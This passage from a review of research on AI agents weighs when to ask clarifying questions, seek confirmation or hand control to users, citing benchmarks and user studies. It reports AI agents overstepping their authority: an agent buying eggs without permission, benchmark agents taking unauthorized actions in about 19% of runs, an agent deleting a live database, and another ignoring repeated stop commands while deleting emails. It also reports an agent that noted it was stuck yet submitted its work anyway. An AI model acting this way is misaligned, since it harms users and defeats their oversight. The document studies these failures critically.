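Dong and colleagues' agent gets one chance to act. In practice, a user who sees the wrong result often says so, and the agent tries again. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that acting can then be informative too, because it may prompt a correction. Their system, REVOIR, compares two values:

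- **Acting:** the expected reward of the action, plus the expected reward of a second attempt if the user corrects it, minus the cost of the correction.
- **Asking:** the expected value of acting once the agent has the answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer.

REVOIR asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 and an agent is 60% sure what the user wants. Asking subtracts 0.2, and correcting a mistake fixes it completely but subtracts 0.3. Acting is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88 and asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent should act. If mistakes couldn't be corrected and were worth 0, acting would be worth 0.6, and the agent should ask.

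This is a good argument for showing the user a list of evening departures without first asking what "later" means, but not for paying for one of them. If correcting a mistake means paying another change fee worth 5, acting is worth 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1. The argument also depends on the user checking the result. Suppose a correction again subtracts 0.3, but the user notices only half of the mistakes, and each unnoticed mistake is worth −4. Acting is then worth about −0.06, and the agent should ask.

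REVOIR estimates these values much as Dong and colleagues' agent does, but it can ask open questions. A model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want, scores how well each fits the conversation, and generates replies the user might give. In the question-answering test, messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words, after which the penalty grows with length.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, to test whether REVOIR adapts when its answers can be corrected. In one version the agent's first answer ended the conversation, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed less help in total, even counting the corrections. Every other method asked more questions and needed more help in total.

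They also compared REVOIR with choosing questions by information gain and with asking until entropy fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, both alternatives gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. More reasoning didn't replace the calculation, since agents prompted in the ordinary way asked very few questions when they reasoned for longer, and their answers didn't consistently improve.

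In a second test, agents planned cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The test did not allow corrections, so it measures the choice of questions and not the new treatment of acting.

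### Training agents to ask

Estimating the value of every possible question takes many model calls. Several groups have tried to train the skill into the model instead.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use one calculation both for choosing questions and for training. Their SAGE-Agent works with software functions, whose settings often have a known list of possible values. Suppose that to make a booking, the agent needs to know which of three flights and which of two fare types the user wants, and each of the six combinations has a probability of 1/6. Knowing the flight would raise the probability of the most likely combination to 1/2, a gain of 0.33. Knowing the fare type would raise it to only 1/3, a gain of 0.17, so the agent asks about the flight.

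The list of values can also make a question unnecessary. If the user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in the contacts has a work number, the agent can call that number without asking. SAGE-Agent penalizes repeated questions about the same setting, and stops asking when the best remaining question adds too little. On ambiguous requests, it got 7% to 39% more of the required function calls right than the comparison methods, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. However, it doesn't weigh stakes, because it treats every wrong combination as equally bad.

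Suri and colleagues then used this measure of uncertainty to weight rewards during training. On When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use a tool, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a three-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a seven-billion-parameter model.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to interrupt a customer-service agent and ask the user questions. Like PROUR's question writer, the model earned a reward when an answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking vague ones. They trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

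| Question-asking model | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The untrained model intervened three times as often as the trained one but didn't help. Questions that a judge considered good helped on retail tasks but hurt performance on the unfamiliar airline tasks. The best method's gain is small, about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. Across five agent models, Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7% with 0.3 extra steps per task.

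A question can be informative without helping the agent finish the task, so CLEAT, Huang and colleagues' method, measures the benefit directly. It continues a conversation from a given point several times, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes letting the agent carry on as normal. If the agent succeeds in 70% of the continuations with the question and 55% of those without it, the question is worth 0.15. A small controller learns to predict this difference, and at test time it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

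The textbook value of information assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of an answer, while CLEAT's measure includes the chance that this particular agent will ignore or misuse it. That chance changes as the agent learns, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it and retrain the controller along with the agent. When they stopped updating the controller, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

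The table gives results with Qwen3-4B on five of the ten settings. "VoI gate" is their adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method with a tuned threshold, and "information gain" is Deng and colleagues' reward.

| Setting | Untrained | VoI gate | Information gain | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel preferences | 26.7% | 49.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Airline service | 23.8% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
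| Retail service | 20.9% | 27.5% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom service | 20.0% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Spotting incomplete requests | 65.7% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, but its lead on the three service tasks is small compared with the variation between runs. The travel result is much stronger, and it doesn't depend entirely on the controller, since the trained agent still scored 59.5% with the controller switched off.

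The method needs a fixed list of things to ask about. It also has to replay the same conversation with the same user many times, which is possible only in simulation.

### Weak points in the calculation

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and high stakes push the threshold towards 100%, where overconfidence does the most damage. With L = 4 and a question cost of 0.2, an agent that estimates p at 97% will buy without asking. If it is right only 80% of the time, buying has an average value of 0, compared with 0.8 for asking.

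Dong and colleagues found their models' beliefs reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, though they note that the method performed well anyway. This is somewhat reassuring, but their agents chose from a short list of conditions, and in Zeng and colleagues' tests on websites, plain stated confidence was no better than chance. A developer can fit the confidence to past outcomes, as trajectory calibration does, or directly measure the benefit of asking, as CLEAT does. Both methods need enough recorded mistakes to learn from, and serious mistakes may be rare.

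The agent can also fail to think of what the user wants. If it considers only departures today, it won't imagine the user answering "tomorrow", so it will calculate that asking about the day has no value.

The cost of a question is also a guess. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they acknowledge is a simplification, though they say the rule accepts any cost function. A tenth question probably annoys the user more than the first, and a question during a meeting more than one at a quiet moment. REVOIR lets the user set the costs, but most users would probably find it hard to put a number on an interruption. The exact figure matters less when stakes are high. As the question cost rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 95% to 50% for a harmless mistake, but only from 99% to 90% when L is 4. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for payments.

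Finally, Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both value a question as if they would act straight after the answer, which can make them act too early. Suppose the user is equally likely to want any of four flights, a morning and an evening one on each of two days. The right flight is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question carries a penalty of 0.3. Asking only about the day raises the chance of being right from 25% to 50%. That gain of 0.25 is less than the penalty, so the agent guesses. But asking about both the day and the time would be worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

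Dong and colleagues' flight results offer weak evidence of this. When questions cost 0.05 each, a GPT-4.1 agent that assumed a cost of 0.01 scored 0.28, while one that assumed the true cost asked fewer questions and scored 0.25. Poor calibration or chance could also explain the difference.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that REVOIR is short-sighted and leave longer lookahead to future work. CLEAT partly avoids the problem, because its continuations run to the end of the task and can include further questions. In the example with four flights, an agent could also ask one question that covers both points: "Which of these four would you like?"

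## Confirmations, interruptions and handovers with real users

A journalist asked Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 documented incidents. The agent may have had high confidence in its choice of eggs, but the journalist hadn't given it permission to buy any.

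An agent that decides whether to ask by weighing the value of the answer has a reason to stop only when it is unsure what the user wants. But some actions need the user's permission however sure the agent is. If a user asks what a later flight would cost, the agent may correctly predict that they will want the 14:30 flight, but it still doesn't have permission to buy it.

An agent that is unsure should ask a clarifying question, such as "Later today, or another day?" If it knows what to do but lacks authority, it should ask for confirmation: "Pay €60 to move to the 14:30?" For some steps, such as typing a password, it should hand control to the user.

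### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured whether agents stay within their authorization separately from their ability. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user didn't authorize. In one, the agent may read a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account. The test software doesn't block posting, because the benchmark tests whether agents avoid unauthorized actions that they are able to take. The agent can always finish the task without such actions.

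The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software. Agents took a listed unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the tasks to pressure the agent to overstep. The agents also used many kinds of tools besides browsers.

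Unauthorized actions were about as common in runs that completed the task (19.1%) as in all runs. More reasoning made no real difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In paired versions of the same tasks, agents took unauthorized actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers won't solve the problem.

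Agents could consult a simulated user, who refused unauthorized proposals but didn't volunteer what was off limits. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Unauthorized actions occurred in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, since a cautious agent may be more likely both to ask and to stay within its limits. The 31.8% also includes runs where the agent asked about other matters, so an agent could ask about one thing and then overstep on another.

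### What OpenAI's browser agent confirms and hands over

Products usually handle authority with fixed rules about kinds of action. OpenAI's cloud browser lets ChatGPT operate websites from a remote computer and keep working after the user closes their own. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (current in late 2026), ChatGPT involves the user in four situations.

| Situation | What happens |
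|---|---|
| Opening a new website | ChatGPT asks for permission by default. The user can choose to have it ask only about addresses that seem unsafe, or to allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. |
| Signing in | The user types the password into a secure form that the model can't see. Another model first checks the request for signs of phishing. |
| Making a commitment, such as a booking or payment, or doing something hard to reverse | ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. |
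| Getting stuck | ChatGPT asks the user to take over the browser. |

Permission to use a site doesn't replace confirmation of what the agent does there. Even if a user has allowed the airline's site, the agent should still ask before paying for the 14:30 flight.

The help page describes what ChatGPT is designed to do but doesn't give a figure for how often it fails to ask. A payment system can add a check that relies less on the model's judgement. OpenAI's release notes announced one such system, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November 2026. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and the agent never sees the real card number. Wallet is available to only some US subscribers so far, and it presumably can't protect a purchase on a site that already has the user's card on file.

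Some agents refuse certain actions. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agent was trained to "actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers." This appears to refer to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. The cloud browser's help page says only that ChatGPT may restrict an action or leave the final step to the user.

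A confirmation also has to describe the action correctly. If an agent has misread 11:15 as 17:15 and writes the confirmation request from memory, the user will approve a 17:15 departure and get the 11:15. The agent could reduce this risk by copying the details from the final booking page just before payment.

### Whether people reject what they didn't ask for

Confirmations only protect users who say no when they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

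Each participant used one of three systems:

- **Approve everything.** The participant allowed or refused every action.
- **Automatic review.** Claude Sonnet 5 had decided in advance which actions could go ahead and which needed the participant's approval.
- **Personal rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

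Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, already combine automatic review with rules of this kind.

| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Personal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

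Personal rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because people avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that these rules referred to them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The difference between this group and the one that approved everything was statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

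The result from the automatic-review group is perhaps the clearest warning for developers. The reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to every participant, and people still approved nearly half of them, so better detection of risky actions wouldn't have helped here.

Not every approval was a mistake. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and 98 of the 109 people who saw that request approved it. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, in which case the confirmation worked as intended. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day about how an assistant should handle various actions. In the personal-rules group, 56 later requests were for overreaching actions that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

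No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made participants more relaxed. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the personal-rules group, although the results were similar without them. It is unclear why that group approved more. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so developers can't use that feeling as evidence that a permission system protects users.

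### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Yan's experiment, the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. This doesn't rule out approval fatigue, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and fatigue may need weeks of harmless requests to develop.

Evidence from other kinds of automation suggests that people may stop supervising a system that usually works. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responsible for checking automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. Their collection also includes a fatal crash involving a driver who had regularly used Tesla's Autopilot for months. On the last trip, the system was on for 37 minutes and gave 13 warnings, but the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds. This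 single crash illustrates the risk but is weak evidence about web agents.

Fatigue would make each confirmation less valuable. Suppose an agent is 95% sure it has chosen the right flight, a mistake would cost €60, and the interruption costs the user €1. If the user catches every mistake, the confirmation saves €3 on average. If they catch only a quarter, it saves 75 cents, which is less than the interruption costs.

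Yan suggests that systems could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, with the user's agreement. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to stop asking about messages to that colleague but keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Letting the user interrupt

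*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension of the same name. At every step, it highlights the element the agent plans to use, explains the proposed action, and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps themselves and then hand back control. The agent receives a record of those steps so it can continue from there.

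The researchers tested it on 27 WebArena tasks:

| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

People working with GPT-4o took 15.2% of the steps and roughly doubled its success rate. They usually stepped in when it was repeating a useless action or had clicked something obviously wrong. With the much weaker Llama model, people took nearly half the steps and succeeded less often than when they worked alone.

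The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system well, and the difference between 95% and 89% is fewer than two tasks. Counting steps also understates the users' effort, because to catch a wrong click within five seconds, they have to watch all the correct ones too. People did 15.2% of the steps, but they may have paid attention throughout.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, used CowPilot to study a broader group. Twenty people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, and the resulting 400 runs form a dataset called CowCorpus. Human actions made up about 22% of the steps in the set tasks and 16% in the tasks people chose themselves.

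People stepped in for three main reasons. Some were correcting a mistake, such as an agent choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others stepped in because the agent was going against their preferences, which they sometimes hadn't stated. A shopper might not think to mention a toothpaste brand until the agent picks the wrong one. People also took over when a page was too difficult for the agent, or before it could take an irreversible action.

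The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

- **Hands-off** users let the agent work and almost never stepped in.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often, did a lot themselves, and sometimes returned control.
- **Collaborative** users made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and consistently gave control back.
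- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, so the data don't show that there are exactly four styles. With 20 people, some groups must be very small. But the differences are relevant to design, because a request that suits a hands-on user could annoy a hands-off user, who may not be watching.

### Predicting when a user will step in

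If an agent could predict when its user was about to intervene, it could pause at those moments and otherwise continue. Guo and colleagues trained models on CowCorpus to predict these interventions. At each step, the model receives the history, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers left out the hands-off users, whose runs contained no interventions.

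They scored the models on accuracy, on F1 for spotting interventions, and on a "perfect timing score", which rewards an alarm at exactly the right step and penalizes earlier false alarms:

score = σ(C − 0.2 Σ d²) / σ(1)

C is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each d is the number of steps between a false alarm and the intervention, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps x to a value between 0 and 1. A correct alarm with no false ones scores 1. One extra alarm a step too early lowers this to 0.94, and one three steps too early lowers it to 0.42. The formula would give 0.68 to a model that never raises an alarm, but the published score for that strategy is 0, so the scoring must have handled missed interventions differently in practice.

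The test set had 251 steps, of which 37 were interventions. The counts of caught interventions and false alarms below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Interventions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
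| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Trained Gemma 27B | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma model raised far fewer false alarms than the larger models, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and its accuracy only matched that of never asking. The paper's claimed accuracy improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points is over untrained versions of the same small models, which did much worse than never asking. Today's leading models might do better than GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and 2025 and were tested without examples or extended reasoning.

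Guo and colleagues then built PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen users, four from the original 20 participants and 12 newcomers, rated it 36.8% higher on average across six questions about things such as effort, control and speed.

The newcomers had never used the older system, so most of the comparison is between different people. The four who returned had used an earlier version first, which could have raised or lowered their ratings. The researchers combined the two groups after finding no significant difference between them, but with only four people in one group, the test could have missed a real difference. The result is encouraging for a design that interrupts less, but it doesn't show how many necessary interventions PlowPilot missed.

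### When the user can't stop the agent

Interrupting only works if the user has time to react and the agent stops when told. Of the 695 incidents in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' collection, 60 involved a visible failure that nobody had a meaningful chance to stop, and in 54 of these the system was working largely on its own. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

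In another 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or pass control to a person failed. An AI safety researcher at Meta had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut it down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt does not reliably stop an agent, which weighs it against its other instructions. A dependable limit has to be built into the software that carries out the agent's actions. For a web agent, that software could hold every payment until the user approves it, and provide a stop button that cuts off the browser without waiting for a response from the model.

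Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. While exploring a booking system, one agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and then couldn't restore their place. The stranger wasn't using the agent, so they had no confirmation prompt or stop button.

### Whether users complain more about silence or needless questions

User complaints might show whether agents ask too little or too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to carry out a task as the user expected. The agent took a consequential action without asking in 276 of them (4.2%) and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%).

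Failing to ask therefore drew more than three times as many complaints as asking needlessly, but it may not happen more often. Users are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, which they usually soon forget. Needless questions were common in the iPrefBench phone tasks, for example. The posts also don't show how many tasks went well. Most came from communities focused on coding or on running models at home, so they may not represent people who use agents for shopping or travel.

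A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users confirmed that complaints are a poor measure of how often failures happen. Each person read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said which they had experienced. The ranking of failures by how many people had experienced them was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Unprompted recall was no better, since none of the 73 mentioned excessive flattery or apology when asked to recall a failure, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it directly had experienced it.

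The failures that participants considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If an agent adds travel insurance to a booking without telling the user, for example, the user may never find out and so may never complain.

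## Testing whether asking the user pays

Researchers can test whether questions are worth asking by running the same tasks with and without them. User complaints can't show this, because nobody knows how the task would have gone if the agent hadn't asked. Such tests can need thousands of conversations, so a language model, called a user simulator, usually plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

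### Four versions of the same task

A fair test gives the agent each task in four versions:

1. **Full instructions.** The agent has all the details it needs.
2. **Details removed, no questions.** It has to guess the missing details or work them out.
3. **Details removed, questions allowed.** The agent decides whether to ask.
4. **Details removed, question forced.** The agent must ask at least once before acting.

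The gap between the first two versions is roughly the most that good answers could recover. The third version shows how much of that gap the agent recovers by asking when it chooses to, and the fourth shows whether asking more often would help. Forcing a question when the instructions are complete is also useful, because any drop in success then comes from the question itself.

Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks in each version, with these invented results:

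| Version | Tasks completed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 80 | 0 |
| Details removed, no questions | 40 | 0 |
| Details removed, questions allowed | 60 | 50 |
| Details removed, question forced | 62 | 150 |

Letting the agent ask questions adds 20 completed tasks for 50 questions, or 0.4 tasks per question. If a completed task is worth €5 to the user and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of their time, the gain is €100 − €25 = €75. Forcing the agent to ask adds 22 tasks for 150 questions, so the gain is only €110 − €75 = €35.

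The average can hide this. Each forced question still brings in 73 cents on average, more than it costs, but the extra 100 questions cost €50 and bring in only €10, because they complete just two more tasks. A test should therefore compare the additional gain with the cost of the additional questions. It should also count the damage from failures, because a wrong booking harms the user more than an unfinished one.

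### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran the first three versions on 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries. Annotators had removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. One query, for example, is for "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how short a stop has to be. The agent can send questions to a simulator that holds the missing facts. If a question is about one of them, the simulator returns that fact. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

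An agent often has to start work before it can tell what is missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Similarly, an agent changing a flight can't ask about a €60 fee until it has found the fare rules. A test that requires all questions at the start would leave out the questions an agent can only ask after it has begun work.

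Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked.
- Recall = missing facts obtained ÷ all missing facts.
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a task has five missing facts, an agent that obtains four of them with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that obtains the same four facts with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%. An agent that obtains one fact with one question and then stops has 100% precision but only 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

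The formula counts a second question about the same fact as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating itself. Ning and colleagues avoid this in iPrefBench, the phone benchmark with a user history, by giving credit only for the first request for each detail.

The table gives the HiL-Bench results. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Tasks and model | Full instructions | Questions allowed | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
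|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

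The steep falls in success are partly due to the test design, since an agent passes only if it finds every missing fact. If a task has four missing facts and an agent finds each one 61% of the time, independently, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database queries. An agent equally good at asking would probably show a much smaller fall on a web task with one missing detail.

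Low recall also has more than one cause. GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty wouldn't fix those failures.

Models can learn to ask better questions, at least on tasks like these. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward for each question about a missing fact and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model's Ask-F1 and success rate rose on new tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software changes. They tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The models in the table date from early 2026 and have stronger successors.

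### What a question gains, and what happens when the user is busy

HiL-Bench contains only tasks that the agent can't complete without asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, also included tasks where the missing detail makes little difference, so the agent has a chance to ask needlessly. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, ran agents on the 285 incomplete tasks, and sorted these into tasks that agents always failed, tasks with varying outcomes, and tasks where agents reliably worked out the missing detail.

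The table shows results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use many different software tools. Each agent had three attempts per task and passed if at least one succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | No questions | Questions allowed | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
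| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The scores are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that those three models could complete. The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions over all 300 attempts. Sonnet completed one more task for about every six questions it asked, and GPT-5.2 completed one more for about every fifteen.

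Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. On 85 office tasks, the gains were 4 to 7 points. On 100 software repairs, GPT-5.2 improved by 22 points, but no other model improved by more than 4. Some of the smaller differences are certainly noise, because Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the software repairs, yet its average partial-progress score was 7 points higher when it could ask.

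Pu and colleagues then changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The next table shows the gains in average score for partial progress on the MCP-Atlas tasks.

| What the agent was told | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| The user is working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
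| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Telling the agent that the user was very busy cut its questions by a third but also lowered progress by 6.6 points, so some of the dropped questions were useful. Telling it not to guess added 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per extra question, compared with an average of 0.13 for the first 186. Which of these settings is best depends on how much a question burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues don't quantify and leave to future work.

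### Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask

PersonaCUABench applies this kind of test to web browsing. Its simulated users reword each of 74 tasks, often leaving out some requirements and adding others. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on these requests twice, once letting it choose whether to ask questions and once requiring it to ask at least one before acting.

Requiring a question raised the share of cases with a question from 38% to 100%, and the average number of steps from 28.1 to 37.6. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.434 to 0.421. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.042 to +0.018, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Scores rose in 36 cases and fell in 49.

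One reason is that agents seldom ask about the information they are missing. Across all nine models, 53% of the optional questions were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Forcing Astra to ask questions didn't lead users to state more of their requirements either. On information-finding tasks, the share of requirements that users had mentioned by the end fell from 0.757 to 0.740.

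Many failures also had nothing to do with missing information. In 59.9% of the cases where a reworded request scored below the original, the agent worked on a requirement the user had raised and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned, so even perfect questions would not prevent most of these failures.

The simulated user also added details absent from the original task in 78% of its answers, and 9% of its answers conflicted with the task. The harm was clearest on 36 tasks, such as booking and messaging, where Astra received the original, complete instructions. Forcing Astra to ask a question on these tasks lowered completion from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs went from passing to failing because the simulated user supplied a new constraint, such as a year that didn't match the site's data. One run went from failing to passing.

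Whether those answers were "wrong" is debatable. Real users do add conditions when asked, and an agent that follows them is serving the user. But agents are scored only on the original task. Agents that stop because the user wanted to see a draft first fail for the same reason, and they account for 11.2% of the cases that lost points. The experiment also had no version with questions forbidden, so it can't show whether the questions Astra chose to ask helped.

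### When a guess scores as well as a question

An agent can also succeed by guessing. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop, find tutorials or save places for a person wearing a camera. In 28 of the tasks, several objects in view fit the user's words, and an agent's first question would get a prepared answer identifying the one the user meant. Six models did these tasks under two conditions, for a total of 336 runs. They asked a question in seven runs, six of which succeeded.

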